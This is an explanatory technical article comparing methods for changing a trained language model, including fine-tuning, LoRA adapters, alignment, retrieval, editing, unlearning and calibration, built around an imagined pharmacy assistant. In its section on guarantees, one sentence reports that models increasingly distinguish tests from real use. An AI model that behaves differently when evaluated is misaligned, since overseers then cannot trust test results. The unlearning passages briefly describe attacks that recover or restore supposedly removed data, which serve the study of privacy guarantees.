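# Ways to change a trained language model: fine-tuning, alignment, retrieval, editing, unlearning and calibration compared

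## What can be changed in a trained language model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark. To produce an answer, a chatbot's software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the function again, until it picks a token that marks the end.

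Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the first stage of training alone takes weeks or months. Owners will want to change a model long before they want to pay for a new one. The methods for changing a trained model are called post-training. The survey *Large Language Models Post-training* (2025) reports that the field grew quickly after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020.

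### Weights, loss and the base model

The model turns each token of the text into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies them by large tables of numbers called weights (or parameters). The last layer produces a score zᵢ for each token i in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, where the probability of token i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j. Everything the model retains from its training is stored in the weights.

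Training sets those weights. The training program feeds in real text and checks what probability p the model gave to the token that in fact came next. The penalty, called the loss, is −ln p. A probability of 0.25 costs 1.39, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and certainty costs nothing. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, use this number, averaged over passages of 1,024 tokens, as their main measure of how well a model performs. The program next computes the gradient, which tells for each weight how the loss would respond to a tiny nudge, and moves every weight a small step downhill:

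new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

In an ordinary "dense" model, all the weights in the layers take part in processing every token, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes of the Qwen3 models it studies. No weights are reserved for ibuprofen, so a training step that improves the prediction of its dosing table also changes weights the model uses to answer questions about opening hours. This is a large part of why it is hard to change one thing in a model without changing others.

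The first and by far the largest stage of training, on text from across the internet, is called pre-training, and it produces what is usually called the base model. "Base model" is more useful in a wider sense, meaning the trained model before the change under discussion, whatever training it has already had. Later changes tend to be small compared with pre-training. For Olmo, an openly documented model family, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens in the first stage of training the 7-billion-parameter version and 45 billion in the family's post-training, less than 1% as many.

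### Four places for a change

People seldom use a language model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. An engineer can intervene in such a deployed system at four places.

An engineer can overwrite the model's existing weights, which erases the old model unless someone kept a copy. The engineer can instead freeze those weights and add new parameters beside them. A LoRA adapter, for instance, is a pair of small trained matrices whose product the software adds to a frozen weight matrix and can later subtract. The engineer can also change the input, because the output probabilities depend on all the text the model receives. For example, placing the current dosing table before the question changes the probabilities without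 changing any weights. Finally, software can rescale the output probabilities after the model has computed them.

Some researchers would add a fifth place to make changes, the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers that pass between layers. Activation steering adds a vector to them while the model is producing an answer. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, argue that steering deserves a class of its own because it changes behaviour locally and reversibly without updating the weights. The case looks weaker given what the engineer has to store. A fixed vector added at one layer amounts to a few thousand extra parameters, and its effects resemble those of other small changes, so steering fits well enough under added parameters. *Why Steering Works* (2026) compares steering vectors, LoRA adapters and local weight updates on models of 7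 and 9 billion parameters. In all three cases, as the intervention gets stronger, the model's preference for the target concept follows much the same curve, which starts as a straight line, then bends and levels off.

Which of the four places a person can change depends on their access to the model. Anyone who can download the weights can change all four. A customer who uses a closed model over the internet controls the input, but can adjust the output probabilities only if the provider discloses them, and can train the model only if the provider sells training as a service.

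### One pharmacy, five requests

An imaginary pharmacy chain has an assistant that answers questions from its staff. The assistant runs on the company's own machines and uses an open model with 8 billion parameters. This size is realistic, since *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) describes a Qwen3 model with 8.2 billion parameters in 36 layers, which its developers trained on 36 trillion tokens. Two years ago, the company trained its model a little further on its own consultation notes.

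Five requests reach the engineer in the same week. A national guideline has lowered the maximum dose of a common painkiller. Head office wants incident reports in a new format. Pharmacists complain that answers are careless and that the assistant will give a dose without asking about kidney function. A former patient demands that a record that was among the consultation notes be deleted. And when the assistant states 95% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time.

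Seven kinds of technique can make these changes. Retraining continues the original kind of training on new text and can change every weight, which would suit the pharmacy if many guidelines had changed at once. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small set of parameters, often an adapter, on examples of the wanted result, here a few hundred incident reports in the new format. Alignment trains the model towards answers that people rate as better or that better follow written principles, so that the question about kidneys comes before the dose. Retrieval augmentation finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the input, which would supply the new guideline without any training. Model editing computes a narrow change to the weights, meant to replace one fact, here the old maximum dose, and leave the rest alone. Unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen data, such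 as the patient's record, from the model. Calibration adjusts the stated confidence so that answers given at 95% are right about 95% of the time.

Several techniques can meet the same request, and one technique can serve different requests. Retraining, editing and retrieval could each deal with the new dose, and an adapter could be used for alignment training as well as for teaching a report format. The field can also be divided in other ways. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) count 48 techniques in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*.

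Deleting the file removes any copy of the patient's record in the assistant's document store. The traces that the consultation notes left in the weights are harder to remove, and they are the reason to consider unlearning. They may also matter legally, since Afdideh and colleagues connect requests to remove such data with the "right to be forgotten" in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

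### What a change costs

Computing cost comes down to counting multiplications and additions. To process one token, the model multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running sum. That is two operations per weight, or about 2N per token for a model with N parameters. Training also needs a backward pass to obtain the gradient. As *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains, this pass has to work out gradients for the weights and gradients for the activations, and each takes about as much work as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore adds 4N, and training on D tokens comes to:

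training ≈ 6 × N × D operations

use ≈ 2 × N operations per token

Kaplan and colleagues set out both rules in 2020, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses the factor of six in its estimates for language models.

Suppose the pharmacy has 10 million tokens of new training text, say 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. Full training on them takes 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. A processor sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in 20 minutes. By the same formula, pre-training the Qwen3 model took about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about 3.7 million times as many.

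Running the model takes 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. A question and its answer total 2,000 tokens and need 3.2 × 10¹³ operations, so the whole training run takes as much computation as answering 15,000 questions, which a busy chain might receive in a week. This affects the choice between training and retrieval. If the engineer skips training and instead adds 2,000 tokens of guidelines to every question, the extra computation matches the training run by the 15,000th question and keeps growing, unless the software stores and reuses its work on the repeated text.

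The rules are approximations that leave out part of the attention mechanism, through which each token draws on earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues give the missing term as 2 × layers × context length × width, where width is how many numbers represent each token. With 36 layers and a width of 4,096, this term adds about 2% to the forward pass at a context of 1,000 tokens. At 32,768 tokens, the native limit of the Qwen3 model, it adds about 60%. Processing long retrieved documents therefore takes noticeably more than 2N operations per token.

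Other corrections depend on the kind of model and training:

- Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their weights, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026) therefore counts active parameters alone. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion per token.
- Frozen weights still take part in the computation. An adapter run skips the gradients for the frozen weights and little else, which leaves roughly 4N operations per token. That is a saving of a third, even where the adapter holds less than 1% of the parameters.
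- Reinforcement learning, a common way of doing alignment, has the model write answers and then trains it on them. In the accounting of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, writing the answers takes one forward pass, a comparison with a reference model takes another, and ordinary training follows. The sum is about 10N per generated token.

Projects are often limited by memory before they are limited by computing power. At 2 bytes per weight, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 GB just to run. Training it takes far more, because Adam, the most common training algorithm, stores extra values for each weight. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counts 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 4 for each of Adam's two running averages. That comes to 128 GB for the pharmacy's 8-billion-parameter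 model.

Training also needs memory for activations, which the backward pass uses. Rajbhandari and colleagues put this at about 60 GB for a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 32 passages of about 1,000 tokens at a time. Recomputing most of the activations when they are needed cuts this to about 8 GB but takes a third more computation.

The figure of 16 bytes is a convention, still used in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), but the total depends on the set-up. *BAdam* (2024) assumes more precise gradients and arrives at 18 bytes, or 144 GB here. The lower-precision formats in *M+Adam* (2026) reduce the count to 9 or 10 bytes, or 72 to 80 GB. All of these totals are well above 16 GB, so a company whose hardware runs the assistant comfortably may still be unable to train it in full.

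### What a guarantee can mean

Before the pharmacy puts the changed assistant back into use at the counter, someone will ask what the pharmacy can promise about it. People use the word "guarantee" for promises of three quite different strengths.

A few claims about the effects of changing a model are theorems. Suppose an engineer makes the probabilities less extreme by dividing all the scores by the same number, greater than one. The division preserves the order of the scores, so the most probable token stays the most probable for every input, and no test is needed to confirm this. But a theorem holds only under its assumptions. The assistant's answers stay the same if the software always picks the most probable token, but they can change if it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots commonly do.

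Some changes can also be undone exactly. Removing an adapter or putting the old document back in the store restores the previous system. Afdideh and colleagues separate such changes from changes to the whole model, which can only be reversed with a full checkpoint, a saved copy of all the weights. Ostermann and colleagues call fine-tuning hard to reverse. That is a little too strong, because a 16 GB checkpoint can restore the earlier weights exactly, but restoring it also discards every other improvement made since it was saved. The checkpoint is also a problem for the deletion request, because it still contains whatever the record left in the weights. Being able to undo a change also doesn't show whether the change did what the engineer wanted.

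The pharmacy will mostly have to rely on test scores for that. Say the engineer asks the changed model 300 questions about the new dose and gets 300 correct answers. If later questions come from the same source as the test questions, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a model that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 0.05 probability of passing all 300. But later questions may differ from the test questions, since pharmacists abbreviate, misspell and ask about two drugs at once, and a test written at a desk may contain none of that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evaluation gap" across the field, where results before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in practice. The causes it lists include outdated tests and test questions that ended up in the training data. It also reports that it has become more common for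 models to distinguish a test from real use.

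## Four views of how to classify the techniques

Afdideh and colleagues give an example of an unhelpful change log entry for a medical AI system. According to the entry, someone fine-tuned the model on hospital data to improve it and add new guidelines. An auditor can't tell from this entry whether the original weights changed, or whether the guidelines went into the weights. In the fuller version, the original weights stayed frozen, the hospital data went into an adapter, and the guidelines went into a document store.

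Researchers disagree about how to classify techniques for changing a trained model. Some pick one distinction and sort every technique by it. Others treat the techniques as a single optimisation problem with different targets. Some unlearning researchers care most about what a model's owner can prove. Afdideh and colleagues describe each technique on six scales at once.

### One distinction is enough

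According to Afdideh and colleagues, five of seven earlier surveys classify techniques by a single property. One obvious choice is the stage of training. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of alignment. The developer first trains the model on example answers, which is supervised fine-tuning, and then rewards the answers that people prefer. Sorting by stage matches how engineers work, because they can schedule, budget and repeat a stage. It fits less well now that some methods, which the paper also covers, mix both kinds of training in a single stage.

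*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws a more informative distinction, based on who wrote the text that the model learns from. In off-policy learning, the text comes from an outside source, such as pharmacists who write 500 example answers. In on-policy learning, the current model writes the answers and then learns from feedback on them.

This matters because a model chooses each token based on the prompt and the tokens it has already written. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these token probabilities. The pharmacists' answers contain only the beginnings that pharmacists write. Suppose the assistant has a 1% chance at each token of writing something no pharmacist would. Only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, of its 200-token answers will contain no such token. In the other 87%, it has to continue from a beginning unlike any in the training examples,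 and its errors can compound. On-policy learning trains the model on those flawed beginnings, but it can hardly reward a good answer that the model never writes. An engineer who knows where the training text came from can therefore tell which failures a training run can correct.

Zhao and colleagues also need to record what kind of feedback the model gets and whether the training is meant to make new behaviour reachable, improve behaviour already within reach, or preserve behaviour from one stage to the next. Their labels depend on the training run as much as on the technique. Preference training, for example, is off-policy if the pairs of answers come from a fixed file, and it moves towards on-policy if the current model keeps writing new ones. The larger limitation is that the distinction applies only to training. It does not cover adding a document to a retrieval store, which involves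 no training text, and Zhao and colleagues do not survey retrieval as a topic of its own.

### One problem with different targets

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, start from what model editing and unlearning have in common. Both should change some answers and leave the rest alone. Luo and colleagues write θ for the old weights and θ′ for the new ones, and they use two sets of test questions, or probes. The set Q⁺ holds questions whose answers should change, such as various ways of asking for the painkiller's maximum dose. The set Q⁻ holds questions whose answers should stay the same, such as the doses of other drugs. The new weights have to meet two conditions:

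on Q⁺: distance(new answers, target answers) ≤ η

on Q⁻: distance(new answers, old answers) ≤ ε

"Answers" here means the probabilities of the possible answers, and η and ε are tolerances. In practice, Luo and colleagues turn the limits into penalties and look for the weights θ′ that minimise their sum:

L_task(θ′; Q⁺) + λ_pres × L_pres(θ′; Q⁻) + λ_reg × R(θ′, θ)

The first term penalises distance from the target, the second penalises drift on everything else, and the third penalises large changes to the weights, for example by summing the squares of those changes. The two λs set how much the second and third terms count.

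Editing and unlearning then differ only in the target. Suppose the assistant gives the old maximum dose a probability of 94%, and the new dose and two wrong ones 2% each. For an edit, the target puts 100% on the new dose. For unlearning, the target is neutral, say 25% on each dose, which would leave the assistant guessing. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of distance, adds up target × ln(target / model's probability) over the possible answers. It is 3.91 for the edit and 1.56 for unlearning, so by this measure the edit requires a larger change.

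This view is useful because it applies the same test to two separate literatures. Anyone who changes a fact in the weights, by whatever method, should check both sets of probes. The formula can also cover adapters, because its third term can include the restriction to small matrices. Luo and colleagues' experiments are closer to editing than the formula suggests, because they train their unlearning method towards a rewritten fact instead of a neutral target.

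A similar argument links supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, y* for the reference answer, r for the reward and ∇ for the gradient. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets out both gradients, which push the weights in these directions:

fine-tuning: ∇ ln π(y*|x)

reinforcement learning: the average of r(x, y) × ∇ ln π(y|x) over the model's own answers y

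Jiang and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, choose a reward that makes the reinforcement-learning gradient equal to the fine-tuning gradient. The reward is 1/π(y|x) if the model writes the reference answer, and zero otherwise. The model writes the reference answer with probability π(y*|x), so the probability and the reward cancel in the average, leaving the fine-tuning gradient. They conclude that most post-training can be written as maximising the average reward minus a penalty for KL divergence from the base model.

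The implied reward is 100 when the reference answer has a probability of 0.01, but only 2 when the probability is 0.5. Fine-tuning therefore puts far more weight on unlikely answers. Jiang and colleagues describe a method called DFT that corrects for this by multiplying each token's loss by its predicted probability.

But "special case" overstates the result. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for a given answer doesn't depend on the model's probabilities, and training increases the average reward. Here the average reward is always π × 1/π = 1, however good the model is, so there is nothing to maximise. The two methods have the same gradient but different objectives. They also need different data. A model that gives each token of a 100-token reference answer a probability of 0.5 would write that answer about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so in practice someone has to supply it.

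### What can be proved

Suppose the pharmacy reports that it has removed the patient's record. The assistant would meet the condition on Q⁺ if it did no better than guessing when asked about the patient. But the patient may want the stronger guarantee that the record no longer influences the weights at all, and no list of questions can establish that.

Inspecting the weights doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose a model has a single weight, which training sets to the average of the data. The weight is 4 whether the model is trained on 2, 4 and 6 or only on 2 and 6. It therefore doesn't show whether the 4 was in the training data, and an owner who did nothing to remove that record could truthfully say that the weight matches a model retrained without it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022), by Anvith Thudi and colleagues, makes this argument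 for neural networks and concludes that an owner can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it ran.

This view classifies techniques by what an outsider could check. Differentially private fine-tuning ranks high because it caps the gradient from each example and adds random noise, which mathematically limits what an attacker can find out about any one record. Retraining without the record supports a claim about the procedure if the logs are open to an auditor. Most unlearning of language models ranks low. Afdideh and colleagues list the available tests, which include attacks that try to detect whether a record was in the training data and attempts to extract the forgotten material. They note that none of these tests proves that the removal is complete, and they cite attacks in which a little retraining brings the material back.

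This is the right view for the deletion request, where the promise is what matters. It helps much less with requests such as the new dose or the report format, because the pharmacy has to rely on test scores anyway and sorting by proof puts nearly all the candidates in one group.

### A profile for each technique

Afdideh and colleagues give each of their 48 techniques a profile, which is its position on six dimensions, rather than a single place in the classification.

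One view classifies techniques by mechanism, meaning what they change. The main categories are updating weights by gradient descent, combining weights by arithmetic, altering the network's structure, adding text to the input, adding to the activations, and searching through candidate answers at the time of use. Because the loss function doesn't count as part of the mechanism, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback have the same mechanism and differ mainly in their data.

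The goals of changing a model fall into five groups: extending what it can do, maintenance, trust (including alignment, fairness and calibration), adding or removing knowledge, and meeting practical constraints such as speed and privacy. The data required ranges from large labelled sets, through preference pairs and document collections, to nothing except the weights themselves. Changes also differ in persistence: some are permanent, some keep accumulating, some are held in files that someone maintains, and some vanish after use. Their scope can be the whole model, a part of it, a detachable module, or only the input and output.

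The sixth dimension, model type, ranges from simple statistical models to language models and models that also handle images or sound. It rules out combinations that make no sense, such as prompting a random forest, a classic method that averages many decision trees.

Afdideh and colleagues started their list from 18 well-known papers in 12 areas. They followed references back to 36 more sources and citations forward to another 69, then added 20 sources from outside academic publishing, such as software documentation and company blogs. The searches ran to July 2026. A candidate got its own row if an engineer could choose it independently and its profile differed from every existing row on at least one dimension, so the 48 profiles all differ by design. They stopped when new candidates no longer required new rows or categories.

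The table also arranges the techniques in nine families. To see whether these are natural groups, Afdideh and colleagues measured the distance between every two techniques. On each dimension, two techniques score 0 if their categories match, 1 if they have none in common, and something in between if they overlap. The distance is the mean of the six scores. From the distances they computed a silhouette score. This compares a technique's average distance to the rest of its own family, a, with its average distance to the nearest other family, b:

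silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

A mean score near 1 would indicate tight, well-separated families. The nine families score 0.017, or −0.035 after projection onto a flat map, so a typical technique is about as close to another family as to its own. For example, full fine-tuning is at a distance of 0.42 from LoRA adapters, which are in the same family. It is closer to retraining (0.37), which is in a different family, because the two have the same mechanism, persistence and scope.

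The low score isn't evidence against the six dimensions. Afdideh and colleagues offer the families only as an aid to finding techniques, and they say that the analysis does not validate the taxonomy. It couldn't, because its input is the profiles that they themselves assigned. The first author drafted the profiles, all three authors reviewed them, and they settled disagreements by discussion. A stronger check would be to have outsiders classify the same techniques from the definitions alone and see how often they agree. The taxonomy also doesn't compare how well the techniques perform, which Afdideh and colleagues leave to future work.

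### Three hard cases

A LoRA adapter adds the product of two matrices, BA, to a frozen weight matrix W. The engineer can keep the adapter in a separate file or merge it into W permanently. Apart from rounding, the assistant's answers are the same either way, but only a separate adapter can be easily removed. Classifying techniques by who wrote the training text doesn't distinguish the two cases. Neither does the shared objective, because it depends only on the new weights, which are W + BA in both cases. Sorting by proof does distinguish them, because detaching a separate adapter undoes the change exactly. A profile also distinguishes them, by scope, but Afdideh and colleagues list adapters as both "partial" and "modular", so the engineer has to say which applies. They also list the change as permanent, which is confusing because adapters are designed to be removable.

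Subtracting a task vector is harder to place. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning. To unlearn some text, an engineer can fine-tune a copy of the model on exactly that text, compute τ = θ_tuned − θ, and move the original model the other way:

θ′ = θ − ατ

where the engineer chooses the step size α. The subtraction uses no training text, so only the run that produced the copy can be off-policy or on-policy. It doesn't minimise the shared objective either. Probes can show afterwards whether the answers have become neutral, but nothing in the arithmetic aims for that. There is no proof of removal, and the exact way to undo the change is a liability here, because anyone who has kept τ can add it back and restore what the model lost.

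The profile is informative in this case. Afdideh and colleagues point out that this kind of unlearning uses the same operation engineers use to merge models, but with a minus sign. The two have the same mechanism and different goals, and the same tests for unwanted interference apply to both, even though the nine families separate them. Afdideh and colleagues leave open whether this kind of unlearning is a separate technique.

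For the last case, suppose the engineer puts the new dosing guideline in a document store, and puts an instruction to ask about kidney function in the system prompt, the fixed text that precedes every conversation. There is no training, so sorting by who wrote the training text doesn't apply. The weights stay the same, θ′ = θ, so this counts as no change under the shared objective, although the assistant's answers do change. An auditor can check both the guideline and the instruction by reading them, so sorting by proof puts them in the same category.

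Afdideh and colleagues describe a similar pair in a hospital: a store of clinical guidelines and a prompt that enforces a report template. The two have the same mechanism, persistence and scope, but differ in goal and data. The store supplies knowledge and needs a document collection, while the prompt controls behaviour and needs only an instruction. A retrieved passage is in the input for one request, but the store lasts until someone updates it, so Afdideh and colleagues advise documenting the persistence of the model and of the system separately.

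### Seven yardsticks

Profiles handle the three cases best, but their six dimensions leave out the resources a technique needs and what it guarantees. Afdideh and colleagues write that a technique's mechanism determines how much computation it needs and whether it is reversible. Adapters are a counterexample because they have the same mechanism as full fine-tuning but take much less memory to train and can be removed afterwards.

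A technique's goal also doesn't show whether the technique is guaranteed to achieve it. Two techniques in the table have privacy as their only goal. Differentially private fine-tuning sets a mathematical limit on leakage. In federated learning, many owners train a shared model without pooling their data, but Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that its privacy still depends on added safeguards.

Adding cost and guarantee to the list, and holding model type fixed because only language models are at issue, gives seven yardsticks. The categories can also be coarser than in the original:

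| Yardstick | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What changes? | Existing weights, added parameters, the input, or the output probabilities |
| Goal | Why change it? | A new task or format, better behaviour, new knowledge, removal, or accurate confidence |
| Data | What does the change require? | Plain text, example answers, judgements, documents, single facts, or data to forget |
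| Persistence | How long does it last? | One request, until someone replaces an artefact, or permanently in the weights |
| Scope | How much of the model's structure changes? | All of it, part of it, an added module, or none |
| Cost | How much computing and memory does it take? | Operations and gigabytes, both for making the change and for each later question |
| Guarantee | What can the owner promise? | A theorem under stated assumptions, an exact way to undo the change, or a test score |

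The other views are still useful within this scheme. It is worth recording under data whether the model learns from its own answers, and the two sets of probes are a good design for the tests that produce a test score.

A separate LoRA adapter for the pharmacy's new report format would have this profile. The engineer adds parameters to teach the format, using 300 example reports. The change is confined to the added module and lasts until someone replaces the adapter file. At 1,000 tokens per report and 4N operations per token, one pass through the examples takes about 10¹⁶ operations, or 24 seconds on a processor sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The pharmacy can promise to restore the old model exactly, but it has only a test score as evidence that the new reports are correct.

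## The case for more training: retraining, fine-tuning and small adapters

The pharmacy's engineer could describe the new incident report format in the system prompt. The description would have to cover every odd case, such as an error that involved two patients or a wrong drug that never left the shelf. Three hundred finished reports already cover many of those cases, and the engineer can train the model on them without anyone writing down the rules they follow.

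This is why many practitioners try training first. The same procedure works for a report format, a tone of voice or a programming language, because it needs only examples of the result. The engineer doesn't have to know which weights matter. New facts, such as the lowered dose, can be harder to teach this way than formats.

### From retraining to partial fine-tuning

Afdideh and colleagues found the term "fine-tuning" used for updating every weight, for freezing some layers and training the rest, and for training adapters. The table separates these options by data, scope and cost for an 8-billion-parameter model. The sizes of the two smaller datasets come from the programming experiments in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024).

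| Kind of training | Data | Weights that can change | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | The whole corpus, say 36 trillion tokens | All, starting from random values | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Continued pre-training | Plain text, say 20 billion tokens | Usually all | 9.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Full fine-tuning | Example answers, say 73 million tokens | All | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Partial fine-tuning | The same example answers | Chosen layers, say the last quarter | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |

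Retraining from scratch discards the old weights, so it is hard to justify for an ordinary update, though it is attractive when someone demands exact deletion. "Retraining" more often means continuing to train the existing model on newer data, on a schedule or when its performance drops. Afdideh and colleagues distinguish two reasons for such a drop. In covariate shift, the questions change but the right answers stay the same, as when staff start asking about a newly popular drug. In concept drift, the right answer to an old question changes, as it did for the painkiller. Software that monitors incoming questions can often detect covariate shift, but it would miss concept drift because the questions look the same as before.

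Partial fine-tuning takes less compute than full fine-tuning because the backward pass starts at the last layer and can stop at the lowest layer being trained. If the engineer trains only the last 9 of 36 layers, the forward pass still takes 2N operations per token, but the backward pass takes N instead of 4N. Memory for weights, gradients and Adam's averages falls from 128 GB to 44 GB. However, the first 27 layers can't change. LoRA can adapt every layer with even less memory.

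### How a LoRA adapter works

Take a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. It turns a list x of 4,096 numbers into another list, Wx. Full fine-tuning can alter all 16,777,216 entries, which amounts to adding a matrix of changes of the same size. LoRA freezes W and requires the matrix of changes to be a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. The number r is called the rank. At rank 16, each thin matrix holds 65,536 numbers, so the engineer trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many as W contains.

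A reduces the 4,096 numbers in an input x to 16, and B expands those 16 into a correction of 4,096 numbers, which the software adds to Wx. Two inputs that A reduces to the same 16 numbers therefore get the same correction, and every correction is a weighted sum of the 16 columns of B.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. BA is then zero, so the model's first answers are exactly those of the base model. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradients for the two thin matrices are:

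for B: g(Ax)ᵀ

for A: Bᵀgxᵀ

While B is zero, the gradient for A is also zero, so B has to change first. If both matrices started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change. Most software also multiplies BA by α/r, where α is a constant that the engineer chooses.

Edward Hu and colleagues introduced LoRA in 2021 and hypothesised that the change a new task requires in a model's weights has a low rank. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) recounts their best-known result, that adapters of rank 1 to 8 matched or beat full fine-tuning on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 while training 10,000 times fewer parameters.

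### Why memory falls further than computation

Training with Adam takes 16 bytes of memory for each parameter that changes, but only 2 bytes for each frozen parameter. Biderman and colleagues calculate that training a 7-billion-parameter model with an adapter 1% of its size takes 2 × 7 + 16 × 0.07, or about 15 GB, compared with 112 GB for full fine-tuning. For the pharmacy's model, the same calculation gives 17.3 GB instead of 128 GB.

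LoRA reduces training computation by only about a third, because the computation still uses the frozen weights. For a square matrix of width N and an adapter of rank r, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) counts 3N² multiplications for full fine-tuning and 2N² + 6Nr for LoRA. At a width of 4,096 and rank 16, LoRA needs 67% as many multiplications as full fine-tuning.

Even that saving may not shorten training time. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA processed about 15% fewer tokens per second than full fine-tuning on a machine with eight H100 processors. They used a public library without optimising it, and LoRA's many small extra multiplications add overhead. LoRA cut peak memory by about 40% with small batches but only 15% with large ones, because activations then took up most of the space.

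In 2023 Tim Dettmers and colleagues reduced the remaining memory with QLoRA, which stores each frozen weight in 4 bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so the software rounds the weights and converts them back to a more precise format whenever it multiplies by them. This rounding would erase most of the small updates made during training, but frozen weights aren't updated. The pharmacy's 16 GB of frozen weights would shrink to about 4 GB, bringing the total to little more than 5 GB before activations. QLoRA doesn't reduce the number of multiplications.

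### Does an adapter match full fine-tuning?

Biderman and colleagues designed a hard test for LoRA. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and on mathematics, using up to 20 billion tokens of plain text or about 100,000 to 400,000 questions with answers. They tried ranks 16, 64 and 256, put adapters on all the main weight matrices, and searched for the best learning rate for each method. To measure learning, they used HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. These are the best scores:

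| Training data | Test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, 20 billion tokens | HumanEval | 26.3% | 22.4% |
| Mathematical web pages, 20 billion tokens | GSM8K | 29.3% | 20.3% |
| Programming questions, 73 million tokens | HumanEval | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Maths questions, 103 million tokens | GSM8K | 64.2% | 63.4% |

LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning on the large collections of plain text. It matched full fine-tuning on the smaller sets of questions, but only at a high rank. On the programming questions, LoRA at rank 16 reached just 35.8% after four passes through the data.

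Biderman and colleagues also examined how full fine-tuning on code changed the model's weights. Capturing 90% of the variation in those changes would require a matrix with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter. This is weak evidence that low rank explains LoRA's shortfall, because adding a little random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar pattern. Biderman and colleagues also acknowledge that a low-rank solution may exist even if full fine-tuning doesn't find it.

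Thinking Machines, an AI company, studied when adapters match full fine-tuning. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two public sets of example answers, using adapters of rank 1 to 512, and compared loss instead of test scores. High-rank adapters followed almost the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed it at first but then fell behind, and this happened sooner at lower ranks.

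According to Thinking Machines, LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning if the adapter covers all the layers and has enough capacity for the training data. Early users often adapted only the attention matrices, but most of the parameters are in the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately. An attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than a feed-forward adapter with 240 million. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so a comparison that uses the same rate for both puts one of them at a disadvantage.

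Earlier experiments suggest that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorising ordinary text takes at most about 1 bit per token. A rank-256 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 700 million parameters, so it could store roughly 1.4 billion bits. That is plenty for 73 million tokens of programming questions and far too little for 20 billion tokens of code, which fits the table. But a rank-16 adapter could store about 88 million bits, also enough for the programming questions, and it did badly on them, so capacity alone can't explain the results. Thinking Machines itself points out that the 2-bit figure describes the limit after very long training, not how quickly a model learns.

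### How little reinforcement learning needs

The capacity argument is stronger for reinforcement learning because each answer provides less information to learn. A 1,000-token example answer gives the model something to fit at every token. When the model writes its own answer and learns only whether it was right, the update is a score multiplied by ∇ ln π(y|x). The gradient depends only on the model and the text it wrote, so all new information about what the engineer wants comes from the score, which provides at most one bit if it only marks the answer right or wrong.

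Thinking Machines trained on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits of information, one per attempt. Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters. The rank-1 adapter reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise.

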